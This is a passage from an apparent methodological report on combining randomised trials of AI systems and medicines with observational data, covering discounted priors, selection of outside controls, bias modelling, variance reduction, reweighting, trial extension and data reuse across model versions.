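Finding no significant conflict between a trial and observational data does not rule out bias. Yang and colleagues describe an analysis that combined 319 patients from CALGB 9633, a trial of chemotherapy for early lung cancer, with 15,166 from a national registry, after a test found no significant conflict. For a tumour of about 4.8 cm, the estimated effect on three-year mortality was −9.4 percentage points (−20.2 to 1.5) from the trial alone and −7.6 (−11.5 to −3.7) with the registry added. The trial's standard error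 was about 5.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a bias of several points.

### Discounted and robust priors

An analyst can count each outside record as a fraction of a record. Bayesian statisticians do this with a power prior. A prior describes what an analyst considers plausible before seeing the trial, and a power prior bases that description on the outside data, weighted by the chosen fraction. A fraction of 0 means using the trial alone, and a fraction of 1 means pooling fully (Gordon and Schuler, 2025, *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials*).

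The next table shows how fixed discounts would perform for the supplier. The third column is calculated with a true effect of 4 points and an unbiased log, and the last three with no true effect and a log that overstates the benefit.

| Value of each log record | Log's weight in the estimate | Chance of detecting the effect | False positives, bias of 2 | False positives, bias of 4 | False positives, bias of 6 |
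|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trial alone) | 0% | 52% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.006 | 20% | 62% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 89% | 4% | 22% | 59% |
| 1 (full pooling) | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A heavy discount is fairly safe because it produces an interval wider than the estimate's random error requires, which leaves room for some bias. But it gains little, because a trial with about 29% more participants would have the same 62% chance of detecting the effect. That trial's false positive rate would also stay at 5% whatever was wrong with the log.

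A biased log can also hide a real effect. If the true effect is 4 points and the log shows none, giving the log half the weight cuts the chance of detecting the effect from 52% to 22%.

Pooling rules that greatly increase power usually fail to control the false positive rate. Suppose the estimates from the trial and the log are both 3 points, and the trial's result is not significant on its own. The assistant may add 3 points. Or it may have no effect, with the log biased by 3 points and the trial's estimate high by chance. An analyst has the same two numbers in both cases, so any rule that leads them to report an effect in the first case also leads them to report one in the second. Gordon and Schuler cite simulation studies in which Bayesian borrowing gained little power once the researchers enforced a strict false positive rate.

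Robust priors let the trial's own data influence how heavily the external data are discounted. In *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls*, Chiam, König and Posch (2025) study a version that mixes an informative prior, based on earlier trials, with a vague one that treats every control outcome as equally plausible. The informative prior starts with 90% of the weight and the vague one with 10%.

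The weights change once the trial's control results arrive. If those results are five times as probable under the informative prior as under the vague one, the odds in favour of the informative prior become 0.9 × 5 to 0.1, and its weight rises from 90% to 98%. If they are 20 times as probable under the vague prior, the odds become 0.9 to 0.1 × 20, and the informative prior's weight falls to 31%.

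Moderate differences between outside and trial controls are the main problem, because they can bias the result without changing the weights much. Large differences exclude the outside data, and very small ones do little harm. In Chiam and colleagues' simulations, the false positive rate rose and then fell as the trial's control outcomes moved away from the historical ones, as it does in the test-then-pool table.

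### Choosing outside controls one by one

Only some people in the outside data may be comparable with the trial's controls. Zhu and colleagues describe two methods for keeping only those people. Both begin by removing people who would not qualify for the trial and matching the rest to trial participants on measured characteristics. One-to-one matching also keeps a very large outside dataset from outweighing a small trial.

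The penalised method predicts each outside person's outcome with two models, one fitted to the outside controls and one to the trial's controls. The difference between the predictions is that person's estimated bias. A penalty then shrinks small estimated biases to exactly zero, and the analyst keeps only the outside people whose estimated bias is zero.

The conformal method measures how unusual each outside person's outcome would be among the trial's controls. Suppose the supplier's trial has 100 control advisers. The analyst fits a prediction model to 50 of them and sets the other 50 aside. The model predicts that an outside adviser will resolve 70% of enquiries, but she resolves 82%, a gap of 12 points. If four of the 50 advisers set aside have gaps at least that large, her conformal p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (50 + 1) = 0.10. The analyst keeps outside people whose p-value is above a threshold,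 and chooses the threshold that minimises the estimated mean squared error.

Selecting outside controls makes the usual confidence interval unreliable, so Zhu and colleagues add a randomisation test. If the treatment affected nobody, every trial participant would have had the same outcome in either group. The analyst can therefore reassign the participants at random, repeat the whole analysis, including the selection of outside controls, and record the new estimate. After 1,000 repetitions, the analyst counts how often the new estimate is at least as large as the original. Bias in the outside data affects every repetition as well as the original analysis, so it cannot make the original estimate stand out from the others.

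Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the method on synthetic data modelled on CALGB 9633, with 335 trial patients and 335 matched outside controls. They measure the effect as the percentage-point gain in three-year survival.

| Analysis | Outside controls used | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Usual p-value | Randomisation test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0 | 5.7 (−3.6 to 15.0) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
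| All matched controls | 335 | 9.8 (2.4 to 17.2) | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| Conformal selection | 153 | 5.8 (−2.1 to 13.7) | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Using every matched control would have made an inconclusive trial look like a success, but the randomisation test did not support that result. Conformal selection reduced the standard error by 15%, about the same reduction as adding 40% more trial patients. The penalised method kept only one outside patient and added almost no precision.

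The randomisation test protects against false positives but does not correct the estimate, which can still be biased. It also tests only whether the treatment affected anyone at all.

Selection works poorly when everyone outside the trial differs slightly in the same direction. If advisers' resolution rates typically vary by 8 points and every outside adviser is 2 points worse than a comparable trial adviser, hardly any outside adviser looks unusual. A usage log could easily have this problem, since a modest difference in motivation might affect all its users.

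### Hand-picked controls

These methods assume that the analyst chose the outside data without regard to their outcomes. Chiam and colleagues simulated what happens when outcomes influence the choice. In their simulation, a new trial had 60 participants, and the researchers could add control groups of 30 from eight earlier trials. About 20% of controls responded, and an effective treatment raised this to 40%. The analysis used the robust prior. Its intended false positive rate was 2.5% because it looked for effects in only one direction.

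| Earlier control groups used | False positive rate, comparable controls | Power, comparable controls | False positive rate, outcomes improving over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 39% | 2.2% |
| All eight | 2.6% | 53% | 4.0% |
| All except the one with the best outcomes | 3.5% | 57% | 5.3% |
| Only those with a response rate of 20% or less | 5.3% | 61% | 6.5% |
| The set most likely to make the new trial succeed | 6.2% | 60% | 7.3% |

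Using all eight groups raised the power from 39% to 53% with almost no extra false positives, so borrowing can work well when the sources are comparable. Choosing among the groups by their results added less than 9 percentage points of power and raised the false positive rate to between 3.5% and 6.2%. In the last column, the response rate had risen from about 14% in the oldest trial to 20%, and even using all eight groups, without selecting them by their results, produced too many false positives.

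Chiam and colleagues also reanalysed a small trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Fourteen of 24 patients responded to the drug and one of six responded to placebo. The trial alone narrowly failed to show a benefit. Adding placebo patients from all eight available earlier trials was enough to show one, and the estimated effect hardly changed, rising from 33 to 34 percentage points. The estimate rose to 44 points when they added placebo patients from only the earlier trial most likely to produce a successful result.

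A developer has far more opportunities than a drug company to select observational data that gives the result it wants. It can choose among hundreds of customers, several versions and many date ranges, and its staff may have been watching the results on a dashboard for months. Registering the choice in advance helps less if they already know the outcomes. A safer rule is to include every source that meets written criteria, such as all customers who installed a particular version in a particular quarter, and to show how the result changes when each source is left out.

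### Modelling the bias

van der Laan and colleagues try to estimate the bias and subtract it. Their method, A-TMLE, needs individual records from both sources, with the same characteristics, treatment and outcome. It first estimates the treatment effect from all the records together. It then estimates how outcomes differ between trial and outside participants who have the same characteristics and treatment, works out how much this difference distorts the first estimate, and removes it.

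Subtracting the estimated bias improves precision only if the software simplifies its model of the bias. In the supplier's example, the log gives 9 points and the trial gives 4, so the estimated bias is 5. Subtracting 5 from 9 gives the trial's estimate of 4, with the trial's standard error. If, for example, the software finds no sign that the gap between log and trial depends on whether people have the assistant, it treats the gap as a shift that affects users and non-users equally. That shift cancels out when the analyst compares the two groups.

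The simplification can be wrong because a small trial may contain too little information to show that the gap differs between users and non-users. Any difference the model leaves out biases the estimate. Van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In their own simulations, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, and the method was up to twice as efficient as the trial alone.

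A follow-up paper, *An Estimator-Robust Design for Augmenting Randomized Controlled Trials with External Real-World Data* (2025), deliberately made the bias model too simple. With randomly chosen outside patients, the intervals contained the true effect only 78–86% of the time. Using outside patients matched to the trial's participants brought this back to about 95% and raised power from 36% for the trial alone to as much as 93%.

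That is a large gain with no apparent drawback, but the simulation's conditions favoured matching. The outside patients came from five sources, and the most biased sources also differed most from the trial in their patients' measured characteristics, so matching tended to exclude them. In a usage log, the most biased records may come from people whose measured characteristics resemble those of the trial's participants, and matching would not exclude those records.

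### DEVOTE with insurance claims

The DEVOTE trial compared two long-acting insulins, degludec and glargine, in more than 7,600 people with type 2 diabetes. Its purpose was to show that degludec did not raise the risk of serious heart events by more than 30%. Van der Laan and colleagues asked whether degludec lowered the risk, and added patients from a US insurance-claims database to both groups. The figures are differences in risk in percentage points, and negative figures favour degludec.

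| Time since start | Trial alone | Trial and claims simply pooled | Trial and claims with the bias modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.19 (−1.18 to 0.80) | −0.91 (−1.57 to −0.25) | −0.59 (−1.12 to −0.05) |
| 1.5 years | −0.70 (−1.89 to 0.48) | −1.03 (−1.83 to −0.23) | −0.65 (−1.29 to −0.001) |
| 2 years | −1.81 (−4.07 to 0.45) | +0.40 (−0.71 to 1.50) | −1.80 (−3.86 to 0.25) |

At two years, simple pooling reversed the sign of the estimate. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain the reversal, but there were good reasons to expect bias. A committee confirmed each heart event in the trial, whereas the claims data could have missed some. The claims data also ran to 2021, while the trial ended in 2017.

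Modelling the bias gives an estimate at a year and a half that is close to the trial's, with an interval about half as wide. Van der Laan and colleagues present this as evidence that degludec is better. But the interval excludes zero by only a thousandth of a percentage point, and a more cautious method in the same paper, which chooses between the trial and the pooled data, gave almost exactly the trial's result.

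The estimate also depends heavily on which outside patients the analysts include. *An Estimator-Robust Design for Augmenting Randomized Controlled Trials with External Real-World Data* applied A-TMLE to the same trial and database but stopped the claims at 2019. The estimate at a year and a half became −1.96 points with all eligible patients and −0.95 after matching. All three estimates (−0.65, −0.95 and −1.96) are statistically significant, but the largest is three times the smallest. Their confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from choosing the patients. Novo Nordisk, which makes degludec, funded the original analysis and employed one of its authors.

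*A Causal Roadmap for Hybrid Randomized and Real-World Data Designs* (2023) also adds outside data to a trial, PIONEER 6, which tested the diabetes drug semaglutide. The estimated change in the one-year risk of serious heart events was −1.30 percentage points (−2.60 to 0.00) from the trial alone and −1.53 (−2.75 to −0.30) with the outside data. The interval became only 6% narrower. Its upper limit moved from 0.00 to −0.30, but about three quarters of that movement came from the change in the estimate, which bias could have caused as easily as better information.

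### Sensitivity analysis

When the bias is unknown, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the result. In the supplier's first example, the pooled estimate is 8.9 and its interval starts at 8.3. The log gets 98% of the weight, so a bias of 8.5 points in the log would bring the lower limit down to zero. The trial does not rule out a bias that large, because the difference between the log and trial estimates gives an estimated bias of 5 points, with an interval from 1 to 9.

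Gordon and Schuler offer a way to set a limit on the bias from characteristics nobody measured. Their limit is

B = C_Y × C_D × S.

C_Y² measures how much of the unexplained variation in outcomes the missing characteristics would account for. C_D² measures how much they would improve the weights that make outside controls resemble the trial's participants. S is a scale factor that the analyst calculates from the data.

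Suppose S is 20 points, and the supplier thinks that motivation, which it did not measure, would give both C_Y² and C_D² a value of 0.1. Then B = √0.1 × √0.1 × 20 = 2 points, and a pooled interval from 3 to 7 would widen to roughly 1 to 9. If both values reached 0.15, B would be 3 and the lower end of the interval would reach zero, so the result would no longer be significant.

The values are hard to choose. An analyst can leave out a measured characteristic, such as experience, see how much the result changes, and assume that motivation matters no more than that. This assumption may be wrong for AI systems, because motivation could be the main reason people take them up.

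In Gordon and Schuler's simulations, a trial on its own needed about 160 participants for 80% power. Borrowing outside controls and then widening the interval reduced that number by between 10% and about half. But the simulations used the correct values of C_Y² and C_D², so the reduction would probably be smaller in practice.

### Primary, supportive or exploratory evidence

Yang and colleagues propose a rule for deciding how much a combined analysis should count, based on two conditions.

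- **Anchor.** A randomised comparison for the quantity of interest remains in the analysis.
- **Prespecification.** The researchers stated the key assumption in advance, and can probe it with knowledge of the field, a direct test or a sensitivity analysis that they also fixed in advance.

When a trial is feasible and ethical, primary evidence must meet both conditions. If the estimate uses outside data, the researchers must also have set a borrowing rule in advance that limits the bias those data can introduce. An analysis that meets only the second condition can be supportive, which means it can strengthen the evidence from a trial but can't replace one. An analysis that fails the second condition is exploratory, even if it uses advanced statistical methods.

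The DEVOTE result is exploratory under this rule because the researchers chose the question and the borrowing model after the trial had ended, even though they kept the randomised comparison in the analysis. The same analysis could have been primary evidence if they had planned it beforehand with a rule that limited the bias.

Yang and colleagues wrote the rule for medicine but say their approach also applies when the treatment is a device built on generative AI. A trial is feasible for the supplier's assistant and for most AI systems used at work, so the stricter version of the rule applies.

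| Analysis of the supplier's assistant | Anchor? | Prespecified and open to probing? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users compared with non-users after someone notices a promising pattern in the log | No | No | Exploratory |
| Trial emulated from company records, with a registered protocol and checks on earlier outcomes | No | Yes | Supportive |
| Log added to the trial after its result turns out not to be significant | Yes | No | Exploratory |
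| Log added under a rule fixed before the trial, with a limit on the bias it can introduce | Yes | Yes | Primary |

The case in the last row is harder to achieve than it looks, because the trial has to measure the same effect as the pooled analysis. If the trial tested the winter version and most of the log comes from the spring version, no randomised comparison supports an estimate for spring. The log also needs an outcome that the supplier recorded in the same way for everyone, which rules out accepted drafts and thumbs-up ratings.

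The rule must also limit the bias. Precision weighting does not do this, and it gave the log 98% of the weight. Capping the log's weight at 20% would let at most a fifth of its bias into the pooled estimate. The earlier table shows that pooling would then help about as much as enlarging the trial by 29%. The supplier employs 1,200 advisers, so it could probably get the same gain more easily by randomising more teams.

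## Using logs without adding them to the comparison

Evaluators can also use observational data without adding it to the randomised comparison. They can use it to reduce the random error in the trial's estimate, apply the result to the people who actually use the system, extend the result beyond the end of the trial, or work out how much of the result still holds for a new version. The methods below are ordered roughly from those that need the weakest assumptions to those that need the strongest.

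### Adjusting for records from before the trial

Much of the random error in a trial comes from differences that existed before it began. Suppose the teams assigned to the energy supplier's assistant happened to have a resolution rate 2 points higher than the control teams' over the previous six months. During the trial, their rate is 5 points higher. Part of that gap existed before the trial, and the supplier can remove that part in three steps.

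1. Take each team's resolution rate from before random assignment.
2. Measure how well earlier rates predict later ones among teams in the same group. Suppose that a team 1 point ahead of another before the trial is, on average, 0.6 points ahead during it.
3. Subtract the head start from the result, which gives 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.8 points.

This requires no assumption beyond randomisation. The head start averages zero across all possible random draws, so subtracting a multiple of it doesn't bias the estimate, even if the multiple is wrong. Calculating the multiple from the trial's own data does add a tiny bias, which disappears in large trials. The records must predate assignment, because adjusting for later records can create a false effect, as adjusting for minutes of use did in the ChatGPT voice example.

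*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) shows that the adjustment removes a share of the variance equal to the square of the correlation between earlier and later outcomes. With a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment cuts the variance by 36% and the standard error by 20%. Without it, the trial would need 56% more participants for the same precision. In the supplier's trial, the confidence interval for all advisers under everyday conditions would shrink from 1.5 points either side of the estimate to 1.2. The interval for the difference between controlled and everyday conditions would shrink from 3.2 to 2.6, which is still too wide to detect a gap of 2 points.

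Technology companies call this method CUPED, the name Deng, Xu and colleagues gave it in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (2013). They halved the variance of experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, but gains elsewhere are usually smaller. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports one new result and summarises two reviews.

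| Trials | Variance removed |
|---|---|
| One test of a search ranking on an online platform, adjusted for each user's earlier outcome | 15.5% |
| Eight large social science experiments | Median about 25%, from under 10% to over 50% |
| 50 biomedical trials, outcomes on a continuous scale | Median 13% |
| 50 biomedical trials, yes-or-no outcomes | Median 5% |

An evaluator can also adjust for a prediction of each person's outcome, often called a prognostic score or digital twin. The AWARE trial compared three doses of the drug tilavonemab with placebo in 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease. After it ended, researchers trained a generative AI model on data from 6,736 people in earlier trials and observational studies, and used it to predict how each AWARE participant would have fared on placebo. Adjusting for this prediction cut the variance by 9–15%, according to Yang and colleagues,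 so a new trial could enrol 9–15% fewer people.

In a more cautious abstract on the same trial, *Assessment of AI-generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025) found correlations of 0.36 and 0.305 between the predictions and two measures of decline, and estimated that the method could reduce the number of participants needed by 5–10%. They work for AbbVie, which makes the drug, and Unlearn.AI, which sells the method. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* notes that an independent method, which looks up similar past patients, saved about as much. A person's weekly output at work is probably easier to predict from their past output than the course of dementia is over 96 weeks, so trials of workplace AI may gain more than AWARE did.

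Researchers can safely adjust for a prediction, but not use it in place of an outcome. Arbour and colleagues tested both on a 600-person survey experiment about organ donation. The unadjusted randomised comparison gave an effect of +4 percentage points, and adjusting for a language model's predictions left that unchanged. When they used the predictions to fill in what each person would have done in the other group, the estimate became −28 percentage points.

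The adjustment can still increase the standard error if the analyst estimates a single multiple from everyone in the trial and the treatment affects some people more than others. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Estimating the multiple separately in the treatment and control groups solves the problem.

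Microsoft used earlier records in a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI for email, documents and meetings. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomised 7,137 workers at 66 firms and compared each worker's activity during the trial with their activity in the months before. Access to Copilot cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. The researchers say the earlier data "greatly improves precision". They used difference in differences, as in the study of programmers at NAV IT, but here random assignment justified the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Copilot.

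Difference in differences subtracts the whole earlier difference between the groups instead of a fraction of it. With one equally variable measurement before and one after, and a correlation of 0.6 between them, this cuts the variance by 20%, compared with 36% for subtracting the best fraction. If the correlation is below 0.5, difference in differences increases the variance. Dillon and colleagues had many weeks of data on each worker, which makes the earlier average a better predictor of later results.

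An outside evaluator can make this adjustment without the developer's logs by testing participants before assigning them or by asking them to share their own records. In *Dear Diary* (2024), a trial of GitHub Copilot at a large software company, researchers collected data on participants' coding for the six weeks before the study from everyone who consented. The developer has no logs for people who have never used the AI system, so the useful records for them are those of their employer, school or clinic.

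### Reweighting a trial to the people who use the system

Reducing random error doesn't make a trial's participants more typical. If the effect differs between kinds of user, an evaluator can transport the result, which means reweighting it to estimate the effect in a different population.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns volunteers to the old or the new version of its assistant. The new version saves light users 8 minutes a day but heavy users only 2, because heavy users had already found ways around the old version's faults. Heavy users make up 80% of the trial but, according to the log, only 30% of all users.

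| | Share who are heavy users | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 80% | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 |
| All users | 30% | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 |

The log supplies only the 30% figure. Both effects come from the randomised comparison, so confounding in the log cannot bias them. The developer has to sort people by how much they used the assistant before the trial, since the new version may change how much they use it.

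Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when the trial contains few of the people who are given the most weight. Here 20% of the participants receive 70% of the weight, so a trial of 1,000 people would estimate the reweighted effect about as precisely as a trial of 390 people who were already a representative sample of users.

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that every kind of user appears in the trial. The developer can check this against the log, at least for traits it records. The assumption fails if the trial leaves out a whole group, such as users under 18, because weighting the participants can't make up for a missing group. It also fails for the programmers who refused to join METR's trial.

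The second assumption is that, among people with the same measured traits, taking part is unrelated to the size of the effect. Suppose the light users who volunteered were unusually curious and gained 8 minutes, but other light users would gain only 5. The true average for all users would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1 minutes, not 6.2. You couldn't detect the error from the trial or the log, because the log doesn't record curiosity.

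Yang and colleagues suggest a rough way to allow for unmeasured traits, using the HIV trial ACTG 175. In the trial, adding a second drug, didanosine, to zidovudine raised two-year event-free survival by 13 percentage points. When researchers reweighted the result to match the measured traits of a group of US patients at an early stage of infection, the gain fell by 3 points to 10. If unmeasured traits could move the estimate by another 3 points in either direction, the benefit would lie between about 7 and 13 points.

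Evidence for this rule comes from 680 replications of social science studies, in which unmeasured differences often mattered no more than measured ones. The rule gives a range of 3.2 to 9.2 minutes in the invented example. Even that range may be too narrow for AI systems, because their users often volunteer because they expect to benefit.

Reweighting also changes only the mix of people, not the study conditions. If a coach sat with every participant, the reweighted estimate describes the effect if every user had a coach. In the worked example of FACTIVE, the core trial contains no one from the broader population, so reweighting it can't produce the everyday effect of 3.6 points. If the evaluator also had results from FACTIVE's everyday groups, a log could supply the 40% and 60% weights needed to average them.

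The effect on each kind of user is harder to estimate than the average effect, and outside data can help here too. In *Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials Leveraging External Data*, Karlsson, De Bartolomeis and colleagues (2026) use trial and outside data together to predict people's outcomes. They then estimate who benefits using data from the trial participants alone, and the predictions only reduce noise in those estimates. Poor predictions make the estimates less precise but, in a large enough trial, do not bias them.

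An outside evaluator needs only a table of user counts from the developer, not individual records. The table has to count users by combination of traits, because knowing that 30% are heavy users and 20% are students doesn't show how many are both. The evaluator could also survey users itself, though the people who answer may be unusual as well.

### Extending a short trial

After six months, the energy supplier gives the assistant to its control teams. It then has no randomised comparison for month 12, because nobody in the trial is working without the assistant. Drug companies often have the same problem when they offer the drug to everyone who was on placebo at the end of a trial.

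Outside records can supply the missing control outcomes if we assume parallel trends. For example, if the outcome is the resolution rate, the records could come from a second site that never had the assistant.

| | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant teams in the trial | 74% | 73% |
| Control teams in the trial | 70% | Unknown without the assistant |
| Second site | 64% | 61% |

The second site fell by 3 points. If the control teams had also fallen by 3 points without the assistant, they would have reached 67%, so the assistant's effect at month 12 is 73 − 67 = 6 points. This method works even if the second site performs worse throughout, provided that its results change by the same amount as the control teams' would have without the assistant. Using the second site's 61% as the control outcome would have doubled the estimated effect to 12 points.

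The randomised result at month 6 does not change. The result at month 12 depends on the second site, and a new telephone system there could distort it. The supplier can check whether results at the site and in the control teams followed parallel trends during the first six months, but they may still diverge later.

Parallel trends also fail if the two groups differ in a hidden trait that affects how fast outcomes change. *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* (Park, Lipkovich and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting for such a trait with two proxies. The first reflects the hidden trait and helps to predict the change in the outcome. The second is related to whether a person is in the trial but has no separate link to the change. For online experiments, the paper suggests earlier use of unrelated features as the first proxy and internet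 connection speed as the second.

The analyst fits a rule that predicts the change in outcome among people outside the trial from the first proxy and other measured traits. The rule is chosen so that its remaining errors are unrelated to the second proxy. The analyst then applies it to the trial's control group and adds the predicted change to that group's last randomised outcome.

Park and colleagues tried this on data from trials of solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and from GERAS, an 18-month observational study of people with the disease. They treated week 28 as the end of the trial and estimated how well the control group would manage daily tasks at week 52. They simulated the outcomes from a model based on the real data so that they would know the right answer. They also hid the score on a standard memory and thinking test, which served as the unmeasured trait.

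| Method | Error, in standardised units | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends with proxies | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Minimal bridge functions | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Synthetic difference in differences | −0.61 | 0.97 |
| Matrix completion | −0.54 | 0.37 |

With a standard error of 0.48, an error as small as −0.005 must be partly luck. Only one of the three other methods missed the truth by more than two standard errors. The simulation was also designed so that the first proxy was valid, which nobody can guarantee with real data. The test therefore shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not that they held for these patients. Three of the five researchers work for Eli Lilly, which developed solanezumab.

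Another approach uses a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term outcome. Suppose that, in a tutoring company's records, each extra point in practice is associated with an extra 0.5 points in the exam. If a one-month trial raises practice scores by 4 points, the company would predict a gain of 2 points in the exam.

This assumes that the tutor affects exam results only through practice scores, and that higher practice scores cause better exam results rather than just occurring alongside them. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 raised practice scores but lowered later ones, so the prediction would have had the wrong sign.

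The relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must also be the same in the records as in the trial. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) shows that if the relationship is linear, it can change over time as long as it changes equally with and without the treatment. Even this weaker condition is doubtful when the records describe older versions of an AI system.

Under the two-condition rule for combined analyses, Yang and colleagues would count an extension as supportive evidence at best. If the supplier cares about the effect at month 12, it would do better to keep ten randomly chosen teams without the assistant until then.

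Whether an outside evaluator can extend a trial depends on who holds the long-run outcomes. An employer's or school's records are enough for the parallel-trends method, but they must include individual data if the evaluator wants to use proxies. The surrogate method usually requires the developer's log if the short-term measure is activity inside the product.

### Reusing a trial when the model changes

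A developer that has tested one version of a model may be able to reuse some of the data to test the next. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose BRIDGE, a trial design for models that classify patients as high or low risk. It reuses data from the cases on which the old and new models agree.

Suppose an earlier trial took women whom the old model had flagged as at high risk of breast cancer, and randomised them to an extra MRI scan or standard screening. A trial of the new model would then have four steps.

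1. Run both models on a large set of routine mammograms to find how often they agree.
2. Keep the earlier trial's results for women whom both models flag.
3. Recruit and randomise women whom only the new model flags. Recruit more of those whom both flag only if the earlier trial had too few.
4. Average the two effects, weighted by each group's share of the women the new model flags.

If the scans prevent 8 advanced cancers per 1,000 women flagged by both models and 4 per 1,000 flagged only by the new one, the average is 6 per 1,000 when each group makes up half of the women the new model flags. The design leaves out women flagged only by the old model.

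Routine data determine the weights, but every outcome comes from a randomised trial. This avoids the confounding introduced by adding a usage log to the comparison. The two trials must still be comparable, and Nercessian and colleagues give a checklist for this.

| What must match | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|
| Population: entry criteria, recruitment, disease rates and response to treatment | Protocols, and participants' characteristics and outcomes |
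| Outcome: definition and measurement | Outcome definitions and follow-up procedures |
| Intervention: what happens after the model flags a patient | Treatment protocols and records of the care given |
| Implementation: how far clinicians follow the model, and how the input data are measured | How often clinicians overrule the model, how soon treatment starts, and scanner settings |

The saving depends on how often the models agree. Nercessian and colleagues measured agreement among the 5% of patients whom each new model rated most at risk.

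| Old and new model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|
| Two sepsis models, the newer with more patient information | 64.8% |
| Two heart models trained to predict the same events | 49.6% |
| Two breast cancer models trained to predict cancer | 46.6% |
| A breast density model and a breast cancer model | 2.5% |

In a simulated MRI trial with the third pair of models, a conventional design would need 20,392 women. With BRIDGE, researchers would reuse 9,503 records and recruit the other 10,889 women. Avoiding 1,901 scans at $1,500 each would save about $2.85 million. The simulation uses the models' actual agreement but assumes a hypothetical earlier trial as the source of the reused records.

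The design is vulnerable to changes in medicine between the trials. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of doctors who start offering more high-risk women tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. The old trial would then overstate how many cancers there are to prevent. If the old trial had enough women flagged by both models, the new trial would recruit none of them and couldn't detect the change. Recruiting a few anyway would provide a weak check. Also, if the first trial overestimated the benefit by chance, every later version that relies on its data will look better too.

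When two models disagree and nobody can run a new trial, researchers can sometimes calculate upper and lower limits on the new model's effect. Suppose the models agree on 90% of patients, of whom 80% recovered in the old trial. The remaining 10% might all recover under the new model, or none might, so its overall recovery rate lies between 72% and 82%. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, set out conditions for calculating such limits from an earlier trial alone. They point out that a model's effect also depends on how much its users trust it. If a new version gives fewer false alarms, clinicians may act on its warnings more often, even when the old version gave the same warning.

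BRIDGE could suit an AI system like the one in EDITH's second AI group, where a low or high rating determines how many experts read a mammogram. It does not suit a chatbot, because an evaluator can't replay an old conversation with the new version. Two versions of a chatbot will rarely give the same reply, and a different reply changes what the user writes next.

Penda's AI Consult is an intermediate case. Two versions might both give a red alert but explain it differently, and the clinician acts on the explanation. The clinician may change the notes after the first alert, so what the software checks next depends on which version gave that alert. BRIDGE assumes that clinicians do what the model recommends, but Penda's clinicians often ignored the advice.

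Yang and colleagues add that generative AI can respond differently to similar inputs, so testing even a representative sample of inputs may not be practical. They describe an FDA discussion paper that considers benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. That confirmation could range from a check on past patients to a new randomised trial. Nobody has yet settled when the two kinds of evidence can be combined into one estimate.

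An outside evaluator can use BRIDGE without the developer's usage logs, but needs individual records from the earlier trial, including the scans or other inputs, and must be able to run both versions of the model on the same cases. Evaluators who might want to reuse a trial should therefore store its inputs and each model output, get participants' consent for later use, and ask the developer to keep the old version available.
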